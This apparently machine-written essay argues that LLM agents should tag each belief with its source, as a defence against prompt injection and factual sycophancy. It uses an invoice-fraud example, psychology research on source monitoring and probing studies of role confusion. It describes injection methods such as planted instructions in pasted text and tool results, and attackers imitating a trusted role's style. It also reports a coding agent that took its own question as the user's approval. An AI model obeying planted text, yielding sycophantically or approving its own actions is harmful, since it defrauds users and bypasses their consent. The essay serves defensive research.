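# Tracking where an AI agent's beliefs come from, as a defence against manipulation and sycophancy

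## Where an agent's beliefs come from, and two ways they are corrupted

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions as well as words. It might search a mailbox, query a database or make a payment, then use the result to choose its next step. An agent's beliefs are the statements it stores, or relies on when it answers or acts, such as what a supplier's account number is or when an invoice is due. Calling these statements beliefs implies nothing about whether the agent has inner experience.

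An agent's beliefs come from different sources, and strangers can write to some of those sources. A source label is attached to a piece of text or a belief and records where it came from. A belief's provenance is its first source and every step that transformed it. Several researchers have proposed that agents keep and consult source labels, which might help against two failures. One is prompt injection, in which an agent obeys instructions that an outsider planted in something it reads. The other is factual sycophancy, in which a model gives up an answer it would otherwise get right because its user asserts a wrong one.

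### One stream of text

*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) breaks an agent's work into a loop of six steps. The agent receives a system prompt from its developer and a request from the user. It may fetch documents from a database, and it may reason in text about what to do. The model then writes a tool call, which names a program and gives the values to pass to it. The surrounding software runs that program. The result goes back into the context, which is all the text the model takes as input, and the loop starts again.

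Ordinary software receives different kinds of input through separate channels, but an agent receives them all through one. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes the model's input as a single stream of tokens (words or pieces of words) that holds the developer's instructions, the user's messages, retrieved pages and the model's own reasoning. Markers divide the stream into roles (system, user, assistant, reasoning and tool), which already serve as coarse source labels. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, defines a role as the field that "specifies the source of each message", and the application, not the model, sets that field.

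Each role also implies how the model should treat the text in it. According to Ye and colleagues, user text comes from outside and needs a response, reasoning text is the model's own and safe to act on, and tool text is something the model should take in but never obey. None of the five roles is for memories, the notes an agent saved in earlier sessions, so a developer has to put them under one of the five.

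Suppose an employee asks an office agent to pay a supplier's latest invoice. The agent looks the supplier up in the company's ledger, which lists a bank account ending in 4417 and a due date of 30 June. It then searches the mailbox and finds an email, sent in the supplier's name, saying that the supplier has changed banks and asking for payment to an account ending in 9082. The employee insists that the invoice isn't due until 31 July. The ledger is right on both points, and the email is a fraud. The model receives all of this as one stream of text, from which it has to work out which account to pay and when.

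### Observed, inferred, told, read

An agent's belief can come from observation, inference, its user, or text that a tool returned. Observation is hard to separate from reading tool output, because the agent can't inspect a company's books directly. A ledger entry and a fraudulent email both reach it as tool results, under the same role.

Some security researchers accept this and distrust all tool results. Wang and colleagues class tool results as untrusted because the agent does not fully control the environment they come from. *RAISED* (2026), a proposal for training agents to resist prompt injection, likewise treats them as the only part of the context that comes from outside the agent's trust boundary. This is too blunt for the invoice agent, because it treats the company's own books as no more trustworthy than a stranger's email and leaves the agent nothing to check the email against.

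A better dividing line is who could have written the text. "Observed" should mean data that outsiders cannot write, such as an entry in the company's ledger or the time on the server's clock, and "read" should mean text that someone else composed. OpenAI reasons in a similar way when it tells its models that instructions in a file checked into the current project directory probably deserve more trust than those in a stray text file in a downloads folder, and that instructions on a random web page deserve none.

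A single tool result can contain both information the agent observed and information it read. The mail server's record that a message arrived at 9:14 is an observation, while the contents of the message are something the agent read. If the ledger's memo field copies what the supplier typed on its invoice, the memo counts as read, even though the account number beside it counts as observed. Tools often remove this distinction before their results reach the model. *PIPES* (2026), a system that screens tool results before they enter the context, gives the example of a browser tool that combines an article, its advertisements and its readers' comments into one sequence, so that the agent must guess the source from the wording. When a tool returns stable, narrow fields, *PIPES* can attach provenance to each field.

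User messages need the same care because people often paste in text they didn't write. In one example in the *Model Spec*, a user pastes an article on productivity and asks for a summary. The last line of the pasted text tells the model to search the user's email for Social Security numbers and forward them. The right label for that line is "read", because someone else wrote it, even though it arrived in the user's message. OpenAI wants the model to write the summary, point out the odd instruction and ask whether the user meant it.

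"Inferred" covers whatever the model produced itself, such as a sum, a plan or a summary. A summary of the fraudulent email is inferred, and it is no more reliable than the email. An inferred belief therefore has to carry the labels of whatever went into it. Computer scientists have long studied this problem as information-flow control. Answers that the model gives from its training also fit best under "inferred", since no document in the context supports them. *Truth for Believable AI* (2026), a design for agents that express doubt, gives these answers a separate tag. Its four tags mark claims from the model's parameters, a retrieval store, a derivation rule and the user in the current session, with no tag for observation. The software sets each tag according to the path that produced the claim, rather than using a classifier to guess it from the text. That seems the right choice, because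 an attacker who controls the wording of a message usually can't control the route by which it arrives. The tags also prevent the agent from stating an inferred claim without qualification or presenting something its user told it as its own knowledge.

When an agent retrieves a memory, it should also retrieve the source label it saved with that memory. Psychologists who study source monitoring have found that people often lose track of where their memories came from, and an agent won't do better by default. If the invoice agent saves the new account number without noting that it came from an email, the number will look like company data next month.

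With labels in place, the agent's beliefs about the invoice look like this:

| Belief | Source label | Role it arrived in |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier's account ends in 4417 | Observed (ledger) | Tool |
| The invoice is due on 30 June | Observed (ledger) | Tool |
| According to an email, the account now ends in 9082 | Read (email) | Tool |
| The user wants the invoice paid | Told by the user | User |
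| According to the user, the invoice is due on 31 July | Told by the user | User |
| The email and the ledger disagree about the account | Inferred (from ledger and email) | Reasoning |

In that table, the words "according to" keep a report from turning into a plain statement of fact. *Stored Is Not Supported* (2026), which deals with agents that keep records over long periods, labels each stored claim as an observation, an attributed report or a hypothesis. It also points out that a digital signature can prove who wrote a message but not that the writer is honest or accurate, so signing the email would be of limited help.

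### Two failures with one shape

OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections*, a guide for the public, says that in this attack a third party, neither the user nor the AI, plants misleading instructions in the conversation. It compares the attack to phishing emails, which trick people into giving away passwords. Ye and colleagues describe it in terms of roles, with low-privilege text taking on the authority of a higher-privilege role. Their example also fits the invoice. A manager's request to transfer funds is routine, but the same request from a stranger could be catastrophic, even if the wording is identical.

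The user in the example means no harm and has probably misremembered a date. If the agent replaces 30 June with 31 July, that is factual sycophancy. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, define this as endorsing a claim because the user appears to support it, when the model would otherwise recognise the claim as false. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) uses nearly the same definition, and notes that early work linked sycophancy to training on human ratings, since raters may prefer agreeable answers. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) uses a broader definition, which includes any affirmation of the user that sacrifices independent judgement, even where nobody has a fact wrong. The narrow definition is more useful for testing source labels, because an experimenter can check whether the agent has the due date right.

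In both failures, a piece of text gains more influence than its source warrants. Shapira and colleagues argue this about sycophancy. Models revise their answers in light of what is in the context, which is usually good, but a sycophantic model gives too much weight to a user's bare assertion. They add that a revision should be judged by the support available at the time, whatever the truth turns out to be. Suppose the ledger had a typo and the user was right about July. An agent that gave way to mere insistence would still have weighed the evidence badly. If the user had instead produced the original invoice with 31 July printed on it, the agent would have had good reason to reconsider, even if that date was a misprint.

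### Authority and credibility

A source label can help settle two separate questions. One is authority, or whether the source may give the agent orders. The other is credibility, or how likely the source is to be right on a matter of fact. The invoice shows why an agent shouldn't merge the two into a single idea of "trust". The user has the authority to order the payment, but the ledger, which has no authority, is more credible about the due date. So the agent should check the user's claim that "it's due on 31 July". If the user says "pay it on 31 July anyway", the agent should mention that the payment will be late and then carry out the order. OpenAI asks for roughly this when it says that the assistant may push back politely but should respect the user's final decision.

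The email contains both an instruction the agent shouldn't follow and a claim it shouldn't accept without confirmation. "Send the money to 9082" is an instruction the sender has no authority to give. "Our bank details have changed" is a factual claim, so an agent that had learned only to ignore instructions in emails could still believe it and pay the thief. Checking the sender's authority won't prevent this, so the agent also has to ask how far it should believe an unconfirmed email about bank details.

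AI companies' published rules cover both whose instructions a model should follow and which sources it should believe. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) calls Anthropic, the businesses that deploy the model, and users "principals". Documents, search results and tool results are "conversational inputs", and the model should treat any instructions in them as information. If a user shares an email that contains instructions, the model should take note of them and then act on its principals' guidance. The same passage suggests trusting a well-established programming tool and being sceptical of unreliable websites. OpenAI's 2025 *Model Spec* ranks instructions by level and puts tool messages and quoted text at the bottom, with no authority by default. OpenAI replaced that version in October 2026, but Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed the changes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the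 hierarchy "fundamentally unchanged", with manipulation by third parties now one of the three main categories of risk.

"By default" matters because a user can give a document authority. Someone who asks a coding agent to build a feature normally expects it to follow the project's instruction files. *RAISED* gives the example of a web page that asks for a confirmation code sent to the user's inbox. An agent that ignored every instruction in tool results could not finish the sign-up. But this authority has limits. In another case from the *Model Spec*, a user tells the model to follow the security procedures on a company wiki. When the model reaches a line that an attacker has added about switching off two-factor authentication, it should stop and ask.

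The vocabulary is not standard. *AuthorityBench* (2026), a test of how well models judge sources, takes "authority" from information science, where it means being recognized as knowledgeable, which is a kind of credibility in the terms above. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) uses a finer distinction from communication research. Presumed credibility rests on general assumptions about a kind of source, such as a government or a social media account, and reputed credibility rests on what third parties report about a source.

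### What would count as evidence

The hypothesis is that an agent which records the source of each belief, and uses the record when it acts and when it weighs claims, will obey fewer planted instructions and abandon fewer correct answers than the same agent without the record. It should also remain about as useful. Keeping the record is not enough if the agent doesn't use it. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a tool result can influence a decision without justifying it, and that a false memory can cause an action while supporting nothing. A log of influences would let an auditor reconstruct how the money went to 9082, but stopping the payment requires something to check the labels before the money is sent.

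The most direct evidence would come from experiments that hold the text fixed, change only the source label or the agent's access to it, and find that behaviour follows. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) reports one. Its memory system gives each incoming observation a reliability

r = min(provenance, content),

where "provenance" is a ceiling set by the channel and "content" is a score for how confident the wording sounds. Confident wording therefore can't lift a message above its channel's ceiling. The experimenters established a belief with four trusted observations and then flooded the system with false ones through a channel whose ceiling was 0.2. The attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attacker got the intended result, was zero. When they removed the difference in trust between sources and left the rest of the system alone, it rose to 100%. This is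 about as clean as such a result gets, but the experimenters assigned every channel its correct level of trust by hand. Whether a working agent can get labels that good is a separate matter, and probably the harder one.

Several findings would count against the hypothesis. Models might ignore the labels, or attackers might forge them. Labels might also spread through an agent's reasoning until it treats everything as suspect. A failure that is harder to notice occurs when an agent resists manipulation only because it disregards everything it is told. Wang, Li and colleagues found that many defences against prompt injection look effective on existing tests because they suppress what the agent reads, but fail on tasks where it has to act on a configuration file or on a condition it discovers midway. Shapira and colleagues found a similar problem in work on sycophancy, where the models that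 yielded less to users also tended to accept fewer corrections from reliable sources. A fair test of the invoice agent therefore has to include a month in which the supplier really does change banks and a colleague has phoned the supplier to confirm it.

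## How people remember, and forget, where they learned something

People have the invoice agent's problem every day, usually without source labels to help them. Someone can be sure that a meeting starts at ten but not remember whether they read it in an email or heard it from a colleague. Psychologists have studied such lapses since the 1970s, often to learn how far courts can rely on eyewitnesses. A stored label might prevent the mistakes people make because they have lost track of a source. But people also repeat false claims when they know exactly where they got them, and a label would do much less to prevent that.

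### Working out the source afterwards

Source monitoring is the process of judging where a memory came from. *Source Monitoring* (Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay, 1993) set out the framework that most of this research now uses. According to this framework, people infer a memory's source from what the memory is like, because memories don't normally come with the source labelled. Memories of things seen tend to contain colours and positions, while memories of things imagined tend to contain traces of the effort of imagining them. Someone who remembers the sound of a news story but no pictures will probably decide that they heard it on the radio.

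People also judge where they learned something by which source seems plausible. *Source memory for advertisements* gives the example of someone who decides they must have read a statement in a left-wing newspaper because it fits the newspaper's politics. This works well only when sources behave as expected, and a forger can exploit it. A bank account number looks like company data, so an employee who has forgotten where they saw the number 9082 might well guess that it came from the company's books.

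People make most of these judgements quickly and automatically. They can also make them slowly, by recalling related memories and reasoning about whether a source fits, but this takes effort.

People often don't store the source when they learn something, partly because the source is often unclear even at the time. *The effect of disagreement on children's source memory performance* gives the example of a person who watches a weather report and comes to believe that it will rain tomorrow. They saw the map, heard the presenter and drew a conclusion from both, so the belief could count as perception, hearsay or inference. The same paper argues that people don't record a source for most of their beliefs when they acquire them. They may well consider a source's reliability when deciding whether to believe it, but they don't always keep the source afterwards. For example, a person can believe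 the forecast because they trust the presenter, and later remember only that it is going to rain.

Some languages require speakers to indicate how they know something. In Turkish, the verb ending for a past event depends on whether the speaker witnessed it or learned of it through hearsay or inference. English speakers can add "I heard" or leave it out. Speakers choose the ending when they talk, often long after they formed the memory. The requirement could therefore improve source memory only if the habit of reporting sources also made people pay more attention to them when they first learned something.

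The framework grew out of work on the narrower question of how people tell what happened from what they only imagined, which Johnson and Raye called reality monitoring in 1981. An encyclopedia entry, also called *Source Monitoring*, gives the example of someone deciding whether they took their medication or just thought about taking it. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Presidential Column*, Johnson recalled the worry that started the research. Psychologists had come to think that people understand events by building a model of the situation, partly from general knowledge. If so, something has to stop people from filling their memories with inventions.

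*And That's the Way It Was?* (Nuest, 1993) describes two of the experiments that followed. In 1979 Johnson, Raye and two colleagues showed people pictures two, five or eight times, and asked them to imagine each picture two, five or eight times. The participants then estimated how often they had really seen each one. Those with vivid imaginations were worse at telling the real showings from the imagined ones. In 1988 Johnson and two other colleagues asked people to imagine words either in their own voice or in another speaker's. People were better at identifying the words the speaker had actually said if they had imagined the other words in their own voice. The framework predicts both results, since an imagined event is harder to tell from a real one when the two memories have similar features.

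### The misinformation experiment

Psychologists usually study the effect of false information on memory with an experiment in three stages. *Memory impairment and source misattribution in postevent misinformation experiments* (Belli, Lindsay and colleagues, 1994) describes a typical one. People first watch a series of slides showing an event, and one slide includes a hammer. They then read an account of the event, which calls the tool a screwdriver for the misled group and just "a tool" for the control group. Finally, the experimenter asks everyone whether the slides showed a hammer or a screwdriver. The misled group chooses the hammer less often than the control group, and psychologists call this difference the misinformation effect. They have reproduced it in hundreds of studies.

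Elizabeth Loftus, whose experiments in the 1970s revived the subject, originally thought that the new information replaced the old. Nuest compares this to saving an altered file under the same name, which destroys the earlier version. A rival view is that both versions survive, as if the altered file had been saved under a new name, but the original becomes harder to find.

In 1985 McCloskey and Zaragoza pointed out that the effect could appear without any damage to memory. Suppose, for example, that 40 out of 100 people in each group remember the hammer. In the control group, the other 60 guess and half are right, so 70 people answer correctly. In the misled group, 30 of the 60 who don't remember the hammer remember reading about a screwdriver, and choose it. The remaining 30 guess and 15 are right, so 55 people answer correctly. The misled group scores 15 points lower, even though reading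 about the screwdriver made nobody forget the hammer.

McCloskey and Zaragoza therefore changed the final question, so that people chose between the hammer and a wrench, which neither the slides nor the account had mentioned. With the made-up numbers, both groups would now score 70. In the real experiment, the difference also disappeared. Later researchers did find a difference on this version, mostly when the detail was conspicuous and several days passed before the test. Misinformation can therefore sometimes damage the original memory, but the standard test can't show that it has. A person who answers "screwdriver" may believe they saw one, or may know that they only read about it and assume the account is right.

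### Asking where each item came from

Lindsay and Johnson tried to separate these possibilities in 1989 by changing the question again. According to Nuest, who later repeated their experiment, participants looked at a photograph of four people in a cluttered office and then read a description of about 400 words. The misleading version mentioned eight objects that weren't in the photograph. Everyone then took a surprise test on 32 objects. Eight were only in the photograph, eight were in both the photograph and the description, eight were only in the misleading description, and eight were new.

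Half the participants answered yes or no to whether each object had been in the picture. The other half took a source test, in which they said whether it had been in the picture, the text, both or neither. The misleading text increased errors on the yes/no test, but not on the source test. Lindsay and Johnson wondered whether the instructions for the source test had revealed that some objects appeared only in the text. They got the same result when they repeated the experiment without that hint and also asked the yes/no group whether they remembered *seeing* each object.

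*Source Memory and Eyewitness Suggestibility in Older Adults* reports a similar experiment with 128 older people, who might be expected to have more trouble remembering sources. The misleading text again increased errors on a yes/no test but not on a source test.

So the people who took the yes/no test probably had much of the information they needed to reject the false suggestions. They didn't use it because nothing in the question made them think about sources, so they answered "yes" when a suggestion felt familiar.

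Nuest's own version of the experiment, which put a week between the photograph and the description, is less convincing. Nuest concluded that asking for sources still prevented the misinformation effect, but there was no clear effect to prevent. Across both tests, people who read the misleading description attributed an average of 1.80 of the eight suggested objects to the picture, and those who didn't read it attributed 1.39, a difference that was not statistically significant. There was also no sign that the type of test changed this difference. People who took the source test did attribute fewer suggested objects to the picture than those who took the yes/no test, 1.16 on average against 2.10, but these averages include people who never read the misleading description.

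The scoring may also have made the source test look better than it was. Nuest gave a point when someone answered "picture" and doesn't mention giving one for "both", although someone who says a suggested object was in both places is also claiming to have seen it.

People were more cautious on the source test. They correctly attributed only 2.24 of the eight picture-only objects to the picture, against 3.48 on the yes/no test. Lindsay and Johnson saw the same effect in their experiment, and explained that the stricter standard that helped people reject false suggestions also led them to attribute some real memories of the picture to the text. Nuest thinks this is a good tradeoff in a criminal trial, where a false accusation is worse than a missed detail. It might be a poor one for an office assistant that has to get invoices paid.

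Questions about sources are also harder to answer when an item has more than one. *Retrieval Can Increase or Decrease Suggestibility Depending on How Memory is Tested* reports experiments in which some people took an extra memory test partway through. The extra test helped them tell sources apart later if every item on the final test had come from a single source, but made them more confused if some items had appeared in several.

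### Real confusion, and giving way anyway

Belli and colleagues found that people sometimes do truly mistake what they read for what they saw, though Lindsay and Johnson's result might suggest that they never do. In the first of Belli and colleagues' four experiments, 72 students watched 79 slides that included four critical details, such as a brand of coffee or a type of tool. They then read an account that contradicted two of those details. Twelve minutes after the slides ended, the students took a recall test. The experimenters warned them that the account was wrong in places and asked them to write down everything they remembered from either source, and to write a detail twice if they remembered it from both.

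The students wrote down a false detail 117 times. In 11 of those cases (about 9%), they wrote it twice, meaning they thought they had seen it as well as read it. That share is small, but the students had an explicit warning and had read the account only minutes before.

The experiment also suggests that misinformation can make the original harder to recall. Students remembered 36.8% of the details that the account had contradicted and 47.2% of those it had left alone. Because the instructions encouraged guessing, Belli and colleagues repeated the procedure with 36 more students, who saw slides without the critical details and so could only guess. Their guesses would have been right for 2.8% of the contradicted details and 7.8% of the others, so guessing could account for about half of the gap. The researchers then removed the two details that people guessed most often and two that people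 rarely recalled. Guessing no longer favoured the details left alone, but students had still remembered 36.5% of the contradicted details and 49.0% of the others. This after-the-fact analysis covered only eight details, and Belli and colleagues said that a firmer conclusion needed better control over guessing.

Other people give the false answer while remembering the true one. Szpitalak and Polczyk (2021), in *Mediators and Moderators of Reinforced Self-Affirmation*, describe earlier research in which the experimenters revealed the deception after the test and asked people what each source had contained. Many of those who had given the false answer correctly reported both versions. In another experiment, some people gave the false answer even though they could consult both sources while answering, so they can't have been misremembering the source.

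Szpitalak and Polczyk think that these people don't trust their own memories. To test this, they raised participants' confidence by having them write about their greatest achievements and giving them positive feedback on their memory. In three experiments, this made participants less likely to accept misinformation. The benefit came through greater confidence in their memory rather than greater general self-confidence.

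This is close to factual sycophancy. The person has the right answer and knows that the other one came from someone else, but defers because the other source seems more likely to be right. Sometimes that is sensible; for example, a witness who glanced at a car for a second should probably defer to a police report about its colour. When deferring is a mistake, the person has misjudged how credible each source is.

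### Delay, warnings and repetition

People who rightly distrust a source may still find its message more convincing as time passes, which persuasion researchers call the sleeper effect. They discount the message at first because of who sent it, but later they remember the message and no longer connect it with the sender.

Psychologists have found the same pattern in eyewitness memory. They showed people a series of slides and then a misleading description, which they attributed either to a four-year-old boy or to a psychologist who specialised in memory. Some people took a recognition test ten minutes later and others a month later. Those who thought the description came from the psychologist accepted many of the false details at both times. Those who thought it came from the child accepted significantly more after a month than after ten minutes, probably because the link between the details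 and their source had weakened. In the invoice example, an employee could dismiss a suspicious email in June and then treat its account number as genuine in July.

An obvious remedy is to warn people. Smołka and Rubínová (2026), in *Misinformation resistance in memory reports of one instance of a repeated event*, summarise the research, including a meta-analysis by Blank and Launay that found warnings effective even after people had read the misinformation. Blank and Launay's explanation is that the experimenter has led participants to believe the account containing the misinformation is accurate, so they see no reason to check it against their own memory. A warning corrects that belief and prompts them to search their memory more carefully. Consistent with this, other researchers found that warned participants took longer to answer questions about details the account had mentioned.

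Smołka and Rubínová's own experiment shows how weak a general warning can be. The 309 participants watched four videos of surveillance missions that followed the same plan but differed in their details. They then watched another witness describe the first mission and get some details wrong. Some of the false details were new, and others came from one of the other missions. Before the memory test, one group heard that other people's reports might be inaccurate and that they should rely on their own memory. The warning reduced errors when people had to recognise the right answer, but not when they had to recall it. People also rejected new false details more easily than those from another mission.

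The borrowed details are a problem for any coarse system of labels. A participant who reports something from the third mission did see it, so the label "I saw this" is true but doesn't identify the mission. An accounting agent would have the same problem with a supplier that sends an invoice every month. The label "observed (ledger)" applies to May's due date as well as June's, and the agent can tell them apart only if the label also identifies the entry.

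Blunter warnings can work better, though their benefits don't always last. When researchers told people that the experimenter was trying to trick them, the warning reduced errors even on a source test, where people were already thinking about where things came from. A week later, the benefit remained only for suggestions people had met several times. For suggestions they had met once, the warning had made the suggestion more memorable, which cancelled the improvement in telling the sources apart.

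Warnings can also make people doubt things that are true. Smołka and Rubínová describe the "tainted truth effect", in which people who have been warned reject correct details because those details also appeared in the discredited account.

Repetition pushes people the other way, towards believing too much. A witness who makes a claim three times gives a listener little more reason to believe it than if they had made it once, whereas three independent witnesses give the listener more. *Experimental and meta-analytic evidence that source variability of misinformation does not increase...* (O'Donnell, Chan and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people make this distinction. Many earlier studies couldn't separate the effect of extra witnesses from the effect of repetition, because each added witness also repeated the claim.

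Participants watched a 20-minute excerpt from a television drama about a bank robbery and then read three interviews about it. The interviews contained six false claims. Some participants read each claim once, and others read it in all three interviews. The experimenters separately varied whether the interviews came from one witness or three. In the first experiment, with 267 participants, repeating the claims made people more likely to accept them, but having three witnesses instead of one made no difference.

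The number of witnesses may have had no effect in the first experiment because nobody noticed the witnesses, who were only code numbers on the covers of the transcripts. For the second experiment, O'Donnell and colleagues filmed the interviews with different actresses, who looked and sounded nothing alike. The number of witnesses still had no effect. When the researchers combined their results with earlier ones, the pattern held, although the analysis of the number of witnesses drew on only eight comparisons, all from their own work and one other study. In an older experiment by Mitchell and Zaragoza, people made more source errors when the same suggestions reached them on paper, on audiotape and on video than when all three presentations were in one medium. But that experiment varied the medium, not the number of people making the claim.

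O'Donnell and colleagues conclude that people respond to how easily a claim comes to mind rather than to information about its source. A claim someone has encountered three times comes to mind easily, and people tend to take that ease as a sign of truth. They may also mistake their own earlier encounter with a claim for independent confirmation of it.

### What this predicts for a system that stores labels

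An agent that saves a source label with each belief doesn't have to infer the source from how the text looks, so neither the look of a forged account number nor the time since it arrived should affect how much the agent trusts it. If the agent trusts the emailed number more after a month than on the day it arrived, it has lost the label or isn't using it. The experiment with the child and the memory psychologist would be easy to adapt to test this.

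Storing a label for a belief's source probably won't be enough. The people who took Lindsay and Johnson's yes/no test seem to have had usable information about sources, but it helped them little until someone asked for it. If agents are similar, asking about a specific belief when the agent is about to use it, such as "Which source gave this account number?", should protect them better than a general warning about suspicious emails at the start of the session. That depends on whether language models can answer such questions accurately, which researchers have begun to examine with reality-monitoring tests.

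The agent should also keep the old belief when a new one contradicts it. If it replaces 4417 with 9082 and labels the new number "read (email)", the label is accurate but the genuine number is lost. The agent also needs to count three copies of one email as one source. An agent that believes whatever appears most often in its memory would repeat the mistake that O'Donnell and colleagues found in people, and an attacker could exploit it by sending the same message again.

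The human evidence gives less reason to expect that labels will cure sycophancy. Szpitalak and Polczyk describe people who gave the wrong answer even though both sources were available to them. An agent could likewise hold "30 June, from the ledger" and "31 July, according to the user", with both labels correct, and still tell the user that the invoice is due in July. To prevent that, the agent needs a way to decide how much weight to give each source on a given question.

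Labels may also make an agent too suspicious. People who had to name their sources denied seeing some things they had in fact seen, and people warned about an unreliable account rejected true details that it had repeated. An agent that has learned to distrust anything labelled "read" might reject a genuine change of bank details.

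## How well language models track who said what

A language model should have less trouble tracking sources than a person does. A person who forgets whether a number came from an email or the company's books has only memory to go on, but the model's input still contains the whole conversation word for word, along with role marks that divide it into roles. These marks protect an agent only if they change how the model processes the text inside them. For example, the tool mark around the fraudulent email doesn't protect the invoice agent if its model processes the email as though the employee had typed it.

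### Looking for the role inside the model

A language model computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token at each layer. Researchers study activations with probes, which are small classifiers trained to detect a property of the text from these numbers. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results, so it tests for the property along a single direction in the activations.

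Ye and colleagues trained a linear probe to work out from a token's activations which of five role marks surrounded it. For each token, the probe gives a probability for each role. A probe trained on real conversations could learn to recognise writing styles instead of the marks, because users mostly write questions and requests, while reasoning text mostly reads like analysis. To avoid this, the researchers took snippets of ordinary web text, such as a notice for a barbecue class, and wrapped each one in all five role marks in turn. The words were the same in every copy, so only the marks could explain any difference in the activations.

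Researchers tried the probe on a short conversation about gardening between a user and gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. With the correct marks, the model's reasoning scored 85% as reasoning on average, while the user's messages scored 3% and the model's final answers 5%. The reasoning score should have fallen sharply when they deleted all the marks, because the probe had learned only what marks do to activations, but it was still 83%. When they put the entire conversation inside user marks, the reasoning text scored 85% as reasoning and only 2% as user text.

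Ye and colleagues conclude that marking text as reasoning has the same effect inside the model as writing it in the style of reasoning, and that style outweighs the marks when the two conflict. They found the same thing in a test closer to the invoice agent's situation, using 200 real conversations and four open models with 20 to 120 billion parameters. When they put text written in a user's style inside tool marks, it still scored 76–88% as user text, depending on the model, and never more than 20% as tool text. Attackers exploit this by imitating the style of a role that the model trusts.

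The scores also predict whether an attack will work. The researchers made 1,000 attempts to get an agent to leak a private file while it was summarising a web page, keeping the planted command the same and varying the text around it. Before the agent wrote anything, they measured how strongly the command registered as user text, then grouped the attempts by score. Attacks succeeded 2% of the time in the lowest-scoring group and 70% of the time in the highest.

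Position in the input matters as well as style. Tokens registered less as system text the further into the input they came, and adding system marks did not change this. This may be why models give less weight to system prompts as the prompts get longer.

The clear result for reasoning text may not hold for every model. Ye and colleagues report in their later write-up that every model they tested separated user text from assistant text well, but fewer had a clear direction for reasoning, and gpt-oss-20b was unusually good in this respect.

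### Asking the model where a word came from

Another approach is to ask the model where a word came from. Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026), in *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, gave six open models a word-pair task that psychologists use with people. On some trials the model received two words and copied the second. On others it received only the first and came up with the second. It then judged whether it had been given the second word or had come up with it, and rated its confidence from 1 to 6.

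In the immediate condition, the question about the source came on the same trial as the word. All six models correctly identified all their own words, but their scores on supplied words ranged from 100% down to 48% for one small model. The perfect score on their own words is limited evidence that the models can tell the two sources apart, since a model that tends to answer "mine" will get its own words right either way. Some errors began when a model miscopied the supplied word and then misjudged where it had come from.

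In the delayed condition, each model went through 10 or 20 word pairs before the questions began. Without feedback on their answers, the models now correctly identified 76% of the supplied words but only 38% of their own. This gap mostly reflects a tendency to answer "supplied", which the models also did for 62% of the words they had made up. Averaged over both kinds of word, their accuracy was 57%, compared with 50% for random guessing. One version of Google's Gemma 3 attributed all of its own words to the user in 376 of 400 sessions. Meta's Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, did far better than the rest.

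Telling the models after each answer whether they were right brought both scores to about 57%, but it did not help every model. The smallest Gemma model began to label its own words as supplied, and vice versa.

In the immediate condition, the models were more confident when they were right. In the delayed condition, their confidence in right and wrong answers differed by an average of 0.001 points on the six-point scale, and depended far more on which model was answering. After a delay, an agent that is certain the user gave it an account number may be no more likely to be right than one that is unsure.

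These results probably understate what a well-designed agent could do. The models had to copy out the supplied words, so both kinds of word appeared in their own messages, and they could tell where a word had come from only by checking the user's messages. Ranjan and colleagues also left the limit on input length at the software's default. If that limit cut off the start of the longer sessions, missing text would explain some of the apparent failures of source monitoring.

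People do better than these models after a delay, but they are far from perfect. They also tend to attribute words they imagined to someone else, and they often make mistakes when their own material resembles what they were given. *The AI Memory Gap* (2025), a study of how well people remember what they made with AI, describes an experiment by Landau and Marsh in which people alternated between solving word puzzles themselves and copying material from the experimenter. They later misattributed a large share of the material. Models, like people, seem to rely on surface features, but models do so even when the input includes the label, like the eyewitnesses who didn't use what they knew about a source until someone asked.

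### Newer models

The models in the word-pair study date from 2024 and 2025, and most are small by current standards. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested more capable models on a related skill: noticing when someone else has written part of the model's side of a conversation. They first found harmless questions on which a model had a stable preference, such as whether it would choose indie games or blockbusters. Then they inserted text arguing for the other choice into the assistant's turn, and asked the model whether it had written all of the earlier text attributed to it.

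Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 detected between 9% and 35% of these insertions, depending on where they were, and raised no false alarms. With the most effective prompting, it detected 95% of insertions into its reasoning. So this model has a good deal of information about what it wrote, but a simple question doesn't always bring it out. When the researchers replaced a turn in an ordinary conversation and asked the model to continue, nearly all models did so without mentioning the change.

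Style was again an important cue. Anthropic's models were much more likely to notice the inserted reasoning when another model had rephrased it, and less likely to when it imitated their own answers. Models were right to rely on style in this experiment because the experimenters had put a false role mark on the text, but style is an unreliable guide. Opus 4.5 recognised its own work well in coding sessions but was close to chance in chat logs, while OpenAI's GPT-5.2 showed the opposite pattern. Opus also cited hidden formatting tags, which the testing software had inserted by accident, as a reason for its judgements. Some models were more likely to claim a coding session as their own if it had succeeded.

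According to Ye and colleagues, the newest closed models can mostly resist text that imitates their reasoning. They seem to do this by discounting any text that sounds like reasoning, including their own, rather than by correctly identifying the role it came from. This gives some protection, but a model that discounts its own conclusions loses some of the benefit of reasoning.

Users have also reported source confusion in everyday use, with no attacker involved. *Claude mixes up who said what* (Dwyer, 2026) collects cases in which Anthropic's coding agent wrote an instruction and then insisted that the user had given it. In one, the agent asked whether it should commit its progress and then treated its own question as the user's approval. Dwyer thought the software around the model had labelled the text with the wrong source, in which case the model may have read the label correctly. Readers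 reported similar behaviour from other companies' products, often in conversations close to the maximum length, which makes a fault in one program less likely to be the whole explanation. Screenshots can't show whether the model or the software is at fault, but an agent that can supply its own approval is dangerous either way.

### Does the probe show what the model uses?

A probe can detect information that the model doesn't use. Mogford, who tests AI systems for weaknesses professionally, compares this to how a thermometer can show that a patient has a fever, but cooling the thermometer won't cure the patient. Mogford repeated part of Ye and colleagues' work on gpt-oss-20b and found effects in the same direction. The next step was to change the model's activations without changing the text, to see whether the attacks would then fail.

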